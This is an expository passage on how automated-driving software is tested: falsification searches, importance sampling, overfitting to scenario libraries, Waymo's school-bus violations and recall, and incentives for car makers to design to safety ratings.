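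Here is an invented example with two ways for a pedestrian to be in front of the car after ten steps.

| Pedestrian's behaviour | Probability of each step | Sum of logarithms | Probability of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still, then leaps into the road | 0.9 nine times, then 0.000001 | −14.8 | 0.4 in a million |
| Walks slightly faster than expected throughout | 0.3 ten times | −12.0 | 5.9 in a million |

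The second sequence is about 15 times as likely, although nothing dramatic happens in it. A search for any crash would return whichever sequence it found first.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, while the US aviation authority was developing it. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for likely sequences of events in which one fails and the other does not. This helps engineers find what has become worse after a software update. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted the method to a simulation in which a car with noisy sensors approaches a pedestrian crossing.

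The failure rate is the total probability of all the sequences that end in a crash, not just the most likely one. In the example, 5.9 in a million is the probability of one exact sequence. If 1,000 similar sequences also end in a crash, the total could be up to a thousand times higher. The estimate also depends on the model of disturbances. If the model gives pedestrians turning back a probability near zero, the search will tend to avoid sequences in which they do.

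### Failures in four open-source driving systems

Testers who know which decisions are hard can target them instead of searching blindly. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo, Autoware and the driving systems that come with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. They reasoned that the critical moment is when a car must choose whether to wait or go, for example when it joins a main road in front of approaching traffic. They varied the test car's speed, the distance of the approaching car and the room beyond the junction, and ran many of the tests close to the point where the right choice changes. They used each car's acceleration and braking to calculate which choices were safe, and every test had at least one safe choice.

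Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect. The defects included rule violations, such as stopping inside a junction and still being there when the side road's light turned green, and blocking, in which the car got stuck.

| Driving system | Tests | Collisions | Rule violations | Software failures or blocking | Tests with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4,654 | 23 | 517 | 879 | 30% |
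| Autoware | 2,269 | 184 | 331 | 0 | 23% |
| Carla | 3,294 | 395 | 348 | 0 | 23% |
| LGSVL | 4,289 | 803 | 482 | 0 | 30% |
| All four | 14,506 | 1,405 | 1,678 | 879 | 27% |

Crossings with a yield sign were the hardest, with defects in half of the tests, compared with 35% for crossings with traffic lights, 21% for lane changes and 17% for merging.

One of the Carla results shows how random tests could miss such defects. The car was waiting to merge, with the next car 40 metres ahead on the main road. It stayed put when the approaching car was 13.8 metres away or closer, and it pulled out safely when that car was at least 24.4 metres away. At the distances tested in between, it pulled out and the two collided. The tests covered distances up to 320 metres, and a distance drawn at random from that range would fall between 13.8 and 24.4 metres about 3% of the time.

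A result with no defects can also be misleading. Autoware had none in 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. Carla's simulated car could brake at an average of up to 15.6 m/s², roughly twice what a real car can do, which makes some difficult tests easier than they should be. All four systems are open-source, and robotaxi companies presumably test their own software far more heavily, so the percentages don't apply to commercial cars.

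### Starting from near misses

Testers can also find failures by looking again at runs that ended safely. Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, predicts where the test car's path came close to crossing another road user's. It then reruns the few seconds around that point with small changes, such as a different model of car or a new steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

In 34,416 simulations, Naziri and Stocco recorded more than 609 failures, all collisions with vehicles, pedestrians or objects beside the road. The best version of Foresee exposed 129% more failures than a method that picked moments at random, and found them 2.5 times as fast. It also exposed 38% more than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor. Adding Foresee to another search tool, DriveFuzz, increased the number of failures exposed by up to 94%. Failures therefore tend to lie close to near misses, which is good evidence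 for using closeness to failure as a score.

Fewer than 2% of the simulations in that study ended in a failure, compared with 27% of Li and colleagues' tests. The difference mostly reflects which scenarios the testers chose, so these percentages don't show which driving systems are safer.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A serious objection to falsification is that a program with enough control over other road users can always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. Developers learn little from such crashes, and trying to prevent them might even make the car worse, for example by teaching it to brake for every oncoming vehicle. In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a test fails a car for a crash it could not have avoided. They argue that most methods for generating critical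 tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do.

Searching for probable failures does not always exclude those in which the car is not at fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) applied ordinary adaptive stress testing to a car at a pedestrian crossing. In the most common type of failure, the car was not at fault. In one typical run, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. In a version with two cars and two pedestrians, the search repeatedly found scenes in which the first car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

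Corso and colleagues responded by rewarding only failures in which the car had behaved improperly. They judged the car's behaviour by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses to danger. With this change, every recorded collision included some improper behaviour by the car, and in most collisions it lasted for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

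This filter can also miss some of the car's mistakes. In Corso and colleagues' version, the car's behavior can count as improper only once a collision is imminent, so a car that approaches a crossing too fast and then brakes as hard as it can might count as blameless. As with a reference driver, whether the car is at fault also depends on the assumed reaction time and braking. The researchers set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay, and they warn that industrial users should choose these values with care.

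Testers can instead ask whether a reference driver would have avoided the crash, or design each test so that a safe choice exists, as Li and colleagues did in 2024. The second standard is stricter because the safe choice is calculated and may require a precision that few human drivers have. It is therefore better for finding faults for engineers to fix than for deciding whether a car is good enough for the road.

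### Crashes that no road would show

The other half of the objection is that an avoidable crash may occur in a situation that never arises. The weakest protection against this is to keep other road users within physical limits. Naziri and Stocco consider their altered scenes realistic by design because the simulator permits them. But their method, Foresee, draws the new steering angle from the simulator's full range, which includes many turns that a car can physically make but no driver would choose.

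Data from real crashes constrain simulated scenarios more strongly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous situations distort how people behave, how vehicles move and how often each situation occurs. Its tool, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the other road users, but it inherits the gaps in crash records.

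If testers filter scenarios too strictly for realism, they remove the edge cases they were looking for. A filter built from recorded traffic might well reject Koopman's dog on its hind legs, straining against an invisible leash. Using realism to rank failures is therefore safer than using it to delete them. Engineers can start with avoidable crashes in plausible scenes and review the crashes in strange scenes later.

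How strange a scenario looks is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search that pushes every quantity to its extreme could miss such failures.

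### Counting faults instead of crashes

A search can find the same fault hundreds of times. In Li and colleagues' tests, LGSVL failed all 53 of its traffic-light scenarios, and in every one it stopped inside the junction. Those 53 failures probably come from one or two faults. The total of 3,962 defects also depends on how closely the researchers spaced their tests.

Corso and colleagues reduced repetition by rewarding the search for finding failures unlike those it had already found. To compare two failures, they divided each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments, counting paths that stayed far apart as different failures.

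This produces more varied crashes, but the path of a crash doesn't identify its cause. A car that cannot detect dark clothing may hit pedestrians in crashes that follow very different paths, while two nearly identical collisions may have different causes, such as a sensor error in one and a bad prediction in the other. Grouping crashes by path is still a sensible first step because it saves engineers from watching hundreds of similar videos.

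### Why plain sampling takes so long

Even a perfectly sorted list of faults doesn't provide a failure rate. The simplest way to estimate one is to draw scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, run them, and count the share that fail. If the true failure probability is p, then n runs produce about np failures, and chance alone typically moves that count by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about

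√(np) / np = 1 / √(np).

To estimate a failure rate with a relative error of 10%, a tester has to see about 100 failures. If one cut-in in 100,000 ends in a crash, that takes about 10 million runs, which the tester would have to repeat for the next software release.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered test. Let I(x) be 1 if the car fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

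p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × I(x).

The first sum is the average of I(x) over real traffic. The second is an average over the altered test, in which each failure has a weight of P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If the test makes a situation 10,000 times as common as it is in traffic, a crash in that situation counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

In the cut-in example, suppose the tester draws more short gaps, so that 10% of the runs fail instead of one in 100,000. If all failures carry equal weight, each one counts as 0.00001/0.1, or 1/10,000. In n runs there are about 0.1n failures, and chance typically moves the count by √(n × 0.1 × 0.9). The relative error is then

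√(0.09n) / 0.1n = 3 / √n,

which reaches 10% at n = 900. Those runs would include about 90 crashes. Adding up their weights gives 0.009, and dividing by 900 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. The tester has needed 900 runs instead of 10 million.

The same reasoning can apply outside simulation. For example, a test fleet could spend more of its time on difficult roads. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that results from a deliberately altered mix of driving conditions may be unrepresentative until the tester corrects them.

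A tester needs some idea of where the failures are before choosing the altered distribution, and a search can provide that. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines search with importance sampling in a simplified test of adaptive cruise control, in which one car must brake behind another. It first fits a statistical model to identify which starting conditions lead to a crash. These conditions form a small region at the edge of the range, which ordinary sampling would rarely reach. Quadrupling the number of runs reduced the uncertainty by about half with ordinary sampling and by nearly three-quarters with importance sampling.

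### How a bad distribution hides a failure

Importance sampling can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose that in the cut-in example, short gaps cause 8 crashes per million cut-ins and low sun on the other car's rear window causes 2. The total is still one in 100,000, but the tester knows only about the short gaps.

If the altered test never includes low sun, the estimate settles at 8 per million. More runs shrink the apparent error but don't move the estimate closer to 10. The formula is valid only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur in traffic, and here q(x) is zero for low sun.

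A small chance of low sun satisfies that condition but hardly helps. Suppose low-sun crashes occur in one altered run out of 100,000. Each then has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.00008 for a short-gap crash if those still make up 10% of the runs. There is a 99% chance that 900 runs include no low-sun crash, in which case the tester reports about 8 per million. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single low-sun crash raises the estimate to about 230 per million, 23 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true rate over a great many repetitions, but the tester runs the method only once.

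The calculated error usually doesn't reveal the problem, because it depends only on the failures that occurred. A single failure with a very large weight would indicate the problem, but such a failure may never occur in the test. It is safer to run a separate, broad search for other kinds of failure first and include whatever it finds in the altered test.

Long scenarios make the problem worse. A run's weight is the product of the weights of its altered decisions. If each of 100 decisions multiplies the weight by 0.8 or 1.2, the result can range from 0.0000000002 to 80 million, and a few runs can make up most of the total. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most testers had used importance sampling only in simple scenarios.

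Another method, importance splitting, divides a rare event into less rare stages. A tester might first collect the runs in which the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, then make several copies of each and let them continue independently until the time falls below 3 seconds in some of them. If there are five such stages and one run in ten gets through each, the probability of getting through all five is one in 100,000. The stages are hard to choose. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian, for example, may go from no apparent danger to a crash with few useful stages in between.

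### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) showed how to apply importance sampling to long drives among many vehicles. The method keeps the weights under control by altering very few of the surrounding cars' decisions. Nearly all the time, these cars follow a model built from recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as a sharp cut-in, with a probability that a neural network has learned. Training rewards the network for reducing the variance of the crash estimate.

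The main obstacle was that danger is very rare in ordinary traffic, so the network had little to learn from. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. They first tried this on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, where it removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

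The table below compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. The last two rows come from tests in which a real Lincoln running Autoware drove round a test track while a computer added virtual traffic.

| Setting | Normal traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
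| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the altered tests, compared with 0.000016% in normal traffic. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough. Because the weights were unequal, the method needed roughly ten times as many, which is still far fewer than testing in normal traffic would have required.

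The study also contains an example of the danger described above. In one variant, the network collected its training data using its own changing behaviour, and the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues used a fixed collection method instead. They could detect the error because they had also simulated about 234 million drives in normal traffic. Testers who need importance sampling because plain sampling is impossible can't make that comparison.

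The estimates are unbiased only relative to the traffic model. If real drivers cut in more sharply than the simulated ones, reweighting cannot correct the result. The study mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather for later work.

### Crash rates since 2023

The same research group at the University of Michigan has since built the method into a test for outside organisations that does not examine the driving system's internal workings. The test, described by Liu and colleagues, has two parts. In the first, the car faces set scenarios of varying difficulty, as in a human driving test. In the second, it drives through altered traffic so that the testers can estimate its crash rate and find failures nobody had thought of. They also count crashes between other vehicles, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a collision without being part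 of it.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both assessments to Autoware.Universe, a current version of the open-source system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had only 6 of the 14 skills tested. Its estimated crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The tests also revealed several previously unknown kinds of unsafe situation. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reported about 3,500 simulated drives for the crash-rate test, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. The crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions.

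These results are useful to Autoware developers, but they are not a demanding test of importance sampling. A car that crashes about every 330 miles would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, so plain sampling could have checked the estimate. At the human rate that Feng and colleagues used, about 1.9 crashes per million miles, 100 crashes would take more than 50 million miles, and the estimate would depend heavily on the weights. A commercial robotaxi would be a better subject because its crash rate is low enough to make importance sampling worthwhile, and Waymo's fleet, at least, has driven far enough on real roads to check the estimate.

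## Repairing a failure without fitting the car to the test suite

Searches and crash-rate tests give the developer a list of failures to repair. Repairing them is the main reason for testing, but it makes the same scenarios a weaker measure of how the car will drive in other situations.

### From a failure to a new release

Take the earlier hypothetical ADS that crashes in low sun when a car cuts in at 22 metres. A careful repair has seven steps:

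1. **Reproduce the failure.** Engineers run the scenario several times, because results vary between runs. If the car crashes in 30% of runs, ten clean runs after the repair have only about a 3% chance of being luck.
2. **Find the cause.** They rerun the scenario but give the planning software the other car's exact position. If the crashes stop, the fault probably lies in detecting the car. If they continue, it probably lies in planning or control.
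3. **Change the software.** They might add recordings with glare to the training data, or write a rule that keeps a car in memory for a second after the sensors lose it.
4. **Vary the scenario.** They change the gap, the height of the sun, and the shape and colour of the other car. If the new version passes at 22 metres and crashes at 25, the fault is still there.
5. **Rerun the whole library.** The new memory rule might make the ADS brake for cars that really have left the lane.
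6. **Release the update gradually.** A few cars receive it first, which limits the harm if it has a new fault.
7. **Watch the road.** Engineers look for the same failure in new recordings, including cases that ended harmlessly, and take any they find back to the first step.

When a repair takes too long, the developer can narrow the ODD instead. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it took its robotaxis off freeways nationwide shortly after California had barred them from freeways in the state. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had entered closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. The recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo is still working on the software. The company had also restricted freeway driving during an earlier recall in 2026, which NHTSA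 says concerned cars that could enter closed construction zones at speed. Restricting the ODD works immediately, but only until the developer lifts the restriction, so the software still needs a repair.

### Why a reused library gives scores that are too good

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, use the second to choose between versions, and keep the third, the test set, for a final measurement. If they check the test set after every change and keep whatever raises the score, they are using it to choose between versions too, and the final score comes out too high.

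A version of an ADS can score better on a test suite through luck alone. Suppose engineers try 20 versions on a library of 1,000 scenarios, and every version has a true failure rate of 2%. Each version fails about 20 scenarios, give or take four or five. If the versions' failures are independent, the best version will fail only about 12. The engineers choose that version and report a failure rate of 1.2%, although it drives no better than the others. Real versions of the same software share many failures, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions tried.

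Direct repairs can distort the score much more. If engineers fix all 20 failures one by one, the library score becomes perfect. The failure rate in new scenarios of the same kind remains about 2% if each repair works only in its own scene, but it may fall close to zero if each repair removes a general fault. The library score is the same either way, so engineers cannot tell from it which has happened.

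A scenario library that engineers have used for repairs is still useful for regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken anything. A failure in such a test is informative no matter how often the engineers have used the scenario. To measure how well the car will handle new situations, they need scenarios they did not use for repairs.

### Held-out tests and fresh recordings

A held-out test is one that the developers have neither seen nor used for tuning. Suppose the company in the example had set aside 300 scenarios at random before the repairs began. If the failure rate were still 2%, the new version would fail about six of them and would have about a 0.2% chance of passing all 300. Passing them all would therefore be good evidence that the repairs worked beyond the original scenes.

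Engineers can easily spoil a held-out set by splitting variants of the same event between it and the set used for repairs. If they make 50 variants of one recorded cut-in and put 25 in each set, the held-out variants will closely resemble the ones used for repairs. Those held-out variants can show whether a repair works in nearby conditions, but to measure an overall failure rate, engineers should keep all versions of a recorded event in the same set.

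The team that repairs the software should also receive only the total score. If its engineers have to study a particular failure to fix it, that scenario moves into the ordinary library, and somebody has to replace it. This approach requires many scenarios, especially to detect small improvements. If each version is tested on its own random sample, distinguishing a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% takes more than 2,000 scenarios per version.

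Randomly dividing the scenario library also can't fill gaps in it. If nobody wrote a scenario with glare, the held-out half won't have one either. Recordings made after the developers finish a version avoid this problem because traffic includes situations nobody thought of. The engineers also could not have tuned that version to them. A developer can use simulations of new test drives, as Waymo did in its review of driver takeovers, but a set of drives stops being an independent test once engineers use it for repairs.

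Fresh recordings take time to collect, and somebody has to notice the failures in them. A crash usually produces a report, but when a car breaks a traffic law without touching anyone, the only record may be the car's own, unless someone else was filming.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until children have finished getting on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon.

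Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the car on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. A test scenario that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the defect.

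The public learned of the problem from an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. The car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

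The Atlanta report led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own video. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, the district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the video showed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

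Waymo had meanwhile noticed from its own data that its cars were passing school buses more often. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a fix before the next regular release. After what the filing calls "successful validation", Waymo installed the update on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped.

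On 5 November, the day installation began, Waymo told the district by letter that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five violations had occurred since the letter, and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Those five violations are poor evidence against the update, because the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The last of the 19 filmed violations was on 14 November, three days before installation finished.

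Later violations are stronger evidence. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes a district spokesman who told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, after the company said it had fixed the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles that all already had the November update, so it publicly recorded the repair without changing any car.

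In mid-December, the district gathered buses and stop-arm signals from across its fleet in a school car park for half a day so that Waymo could record the buses and their flashing lights. WIRED described the event in an article excerpted in Briefly's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses*. More recordings could help a system that has trouble recognising the lights, but they would help less with the defect in the recall, in which the software yielded to the bus and then drove on for another reason.

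The violations continued into the new year, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News. Five of those came in the eight weeks after the update. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have counted about 12 in eight full weeks of school, or perhaps eight allowing for the holidays. The update may well have reduced the rate, but the difference between five and eight could easily be chance.

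### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one of the later violations had a different cause from the one Waymo described in its recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

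While the car waited, three other vehicles passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed it, but nobody was hit.

In the defect that led to Waymo's recall, the software drove the car on because it misjudged the need to clear the way. On 12 January, the car stopped correctly, but a human assistant then gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the software's priorities would not prevent the assistant's mistake. The software was still involved, because it sent the assistant a query about signals in view of its own cameras and then acted on a single answer. A developer could reduce the risk by training assistants, improving what they see on screen, or requiring a second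 check before the car passes anything that might be a school bus.

Scenario tests can include this kind of error. In simulation, a tester can stop the car beside a bus with active signals, supply the answer "No", and check whether the car remains stopped. The tester can also vary how long the answer takes and whether other vehicles pass the bus in the meantime. Testing the driving software alone would miss the failure because the wrong information comes from outside the car.

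The causes of the other violations after the update are less clear. One, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route. In another, on 19 January, a robotaxi passed a bus while children waited to cross, according to a summary of The Verge's reporting in Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*. The NTSB later added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. There may have been more than one cause even before the update, since Waymo attributed 12 citations to the recalled defect, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations unexplained.

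### Where the investigations stand

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

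The rate of incidents may have changed even though most of them happened after the update. The defect had been widespread for only about two months before Waymo finished installing the update. The fleet has grown since then, and its weekly mileage has nearly doubled from about 2 million in October 2025. To calculate a rate, investigators need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked for that number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

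The same figures would help to test whether Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the company's chief safety officer said he was confident that they were. He may be right, and five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. But a fair comparison needs violations per encounter for both groups, and a few dozen incidents without a collision are not enough to show that passing a bus is safe.

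The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. When its investigation opened in January, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

Waymo's repair passed the company's validation but was still incomplete. There is no public evidence that it was overfitted, meaning that it worked in the scenes used to develop it but not in similar new ones. To test for that, investigators would need to run the updated software on the original scenes and on new encounters with the same kind of bus and traffic. If it passed only the original scenes, overfitting would be a reasonable explanation. If it passed both, they would have to look for another cause, such as remote assistance.

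### Overfitting in research benchmarks

Researchers can study these problems more easily in public benchmarks, which give everyone the same driving data and scoring rules. *NuPlan* (2021) describes one that tests planning software in three ways. In the open-loop test, the software proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, without controlling the car, and is scored on how closely that path matches the human driver's. In the two closed-loop tests, the software drives a simulated car. The surrounding traffic follows a recording in one test and reacts to the car in the other.

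A planner can do well in the open-loop test without driving well. Most of the time, a car keeps moving much as it has been, so its current speed predicts fairly well where it will be in a few seconds. Zhiqi Li and colleagues (2024) found that models could score well on a popular open-loop benchmark using only the car's own speed and movement. Such a model could match the human driver on quiet streets but would have no way to detect a child in the road.

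In a closed loop, small mistakes build up. A planner that drifts slightly to the left must continue from a position the human driver never occupied, and it may not have learned how to recover. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found that planners trained on human driving excelled in nuPlan's open-loop test but struggled in its closed-loop tests. The Intelligent Driver Model, the same simple rule-based driver that Parashar and Fan tested, got the highest closed-loop scores. However, the benchmark used a similar model to control the reacting traffic, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage. A planner built on the same assumptions as the simulated traffic can score well without driving as well among real drivers.

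Dauner and colleagues found an even clearer gap between score and driving in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Planners had to give up some closed-loop performance to do well in the open-loop test. When the researchers added a learned forecast of the car's path to a rule-based planner, the open-loop score rose but the car drove exactly as before. This happened because the score covers the whole proposed path, while the car follows only the beginning of each path before a new one replaces it. The researchers advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of planning, although they ran all their experiments in the nuPlan simulator.

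These results show that the test measures driving poorly, which is a different problem from software fitted to particular scenes. New recordings would not solve it, because the same model could use the car's speed to score well again. A held-out test helps only if its score measures something that matters on the road.

Researchers can check whether a planner has been fitted to particular scenes by altering the benchmark's routes slightly and comparing its results on each original route and its altered version. They might move a parked van ten metres or replace one junction with another of the same kind. Suppose a planner completes 90 of 100 original routes and 70 of the altered ones. In 24 pairs it completes only the original, and in four it completes only the altered version. If the changes made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The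 altered routes might be harder, so researchers should also run a planner that nobody has tuned on the benchmark. If that planner does equally well on both sets, the first planner's drop is probably due to overfitting.

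## How vehicles have been designed to pass tests

A car maker has a much stronger reason to concentrate on the situations in a test than researchers who tune a planner to a benchmark. It can use a good safety rating to sell cars, while the researchers gain little beyond a better score. Engineers design to the test when their work improves the test result more than it improves safety outside the test. A limited budget and a published list of tests are enough to lead honest engineers to do this.

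Most of the evidence comes from ordinary cars and driver-assistance systems, because outsiders have tested those for decades. It shows how manufacturers respond to tests, but it doesn't measure how well driverless cars perform.

### Effort follows measurement

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when someone can measure only some parts of the work they pay for. One of their examples is teachers paid according to their students' test scores. Critics of this arrangement feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

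In the simplest version of the model, applied to cars, a maker divides its engineering effort between tested situations (t₁) and untested ones (t₂). The cost C depends only on the total, because the same engineers can work on either. The reward depends only on the test and rises by α for each unit of tested effort. The maker therefore chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

When the maker moves an hour of work from untested to tested situations, its costs stay the same and its reward rises by α. It therefore moves every hour it can, even if α is small. A larger reward makes it work harder, but all the extra work goes into tested situations.

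In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker willingly does a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide it among the parts of the job. If the unmeasured part is essential, the best contract may therefore include no bonus. In their example, a bonus for finishing a house renovation on time would draw the contractor's attention away from details that the owner cares about but can't easily measure.

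A car maker's position is less extreme. Lawsuits, recalls and bad publicity give it some reason to care about untested situations, and some engineering helps in both kinds. A more general version of the model allows for this. If the measurement is exact, the best strength for the reward is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on tested and untested situations, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the maker takes away from untested situations for each unit it adds to tested ones. If the ratio is 0.3 and both kinds of effort are equally valuable, the reward for effort on tested situations should be 70% of what that effort is worth on its own.

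The ratio becomes negative if work on the tested situations makes work on the others easier, which justifies a stronger reward. A better camera developed for one test may help the car in thousands of other situations, but a steel brace in one corner helps only in crashes at that corner. Much of the disagreement about safety ratings is about which kind of improvement a test encourages.

### A rating that prefers the less safe car

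Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations that could lead to a crash, and cars avoid the crash 60% of the time in each. A rating programme tests four of them. Maker A perfects its car's performance in those four and changes nothing else. Maker B improves its car's performance in all 100.

| | Four tested situations | 96 untested situations | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 60% |
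| Maker A | 100% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Maker B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Maker A's overall figure is (4 × 100 + 96 × 60) / 100 = 61.6%. Its cars still crash in 38.4% of the situations, nearly twice as often as Maker B's. But A is rated 100% and B 80%, so a buyer who trusts the rating chooses the less safe car.

This result depends on two assumptions, which are that the tested situations make up only 4% of the total and that improving them helps nowhere else. Let w be the share of real situations that the tests represent, and let s be the carry-over, meaning the gain in untested situations for each point gained in the tested ones. Maker A's overall gain, in percentage points, is then

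40 × [w + (1 − w)s].

With w = 0.04 and s = 0, Maker A gains 1.6 points. It would match B's gain of 20 points if the tested situations made up half of all real ones, even with no carry-over. It would also match B if the tested situations still made up only 4% but each point gained in them added about 0.48 points in the others.

Engineering done to improve test results rarely improves safety as much in real crashes, so almost every maker designs to the test to some degree. This becomes a serious problem when the tests represent few real crashes and the engineering has almost no benefit outside them.

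### Stronger on the driver's side

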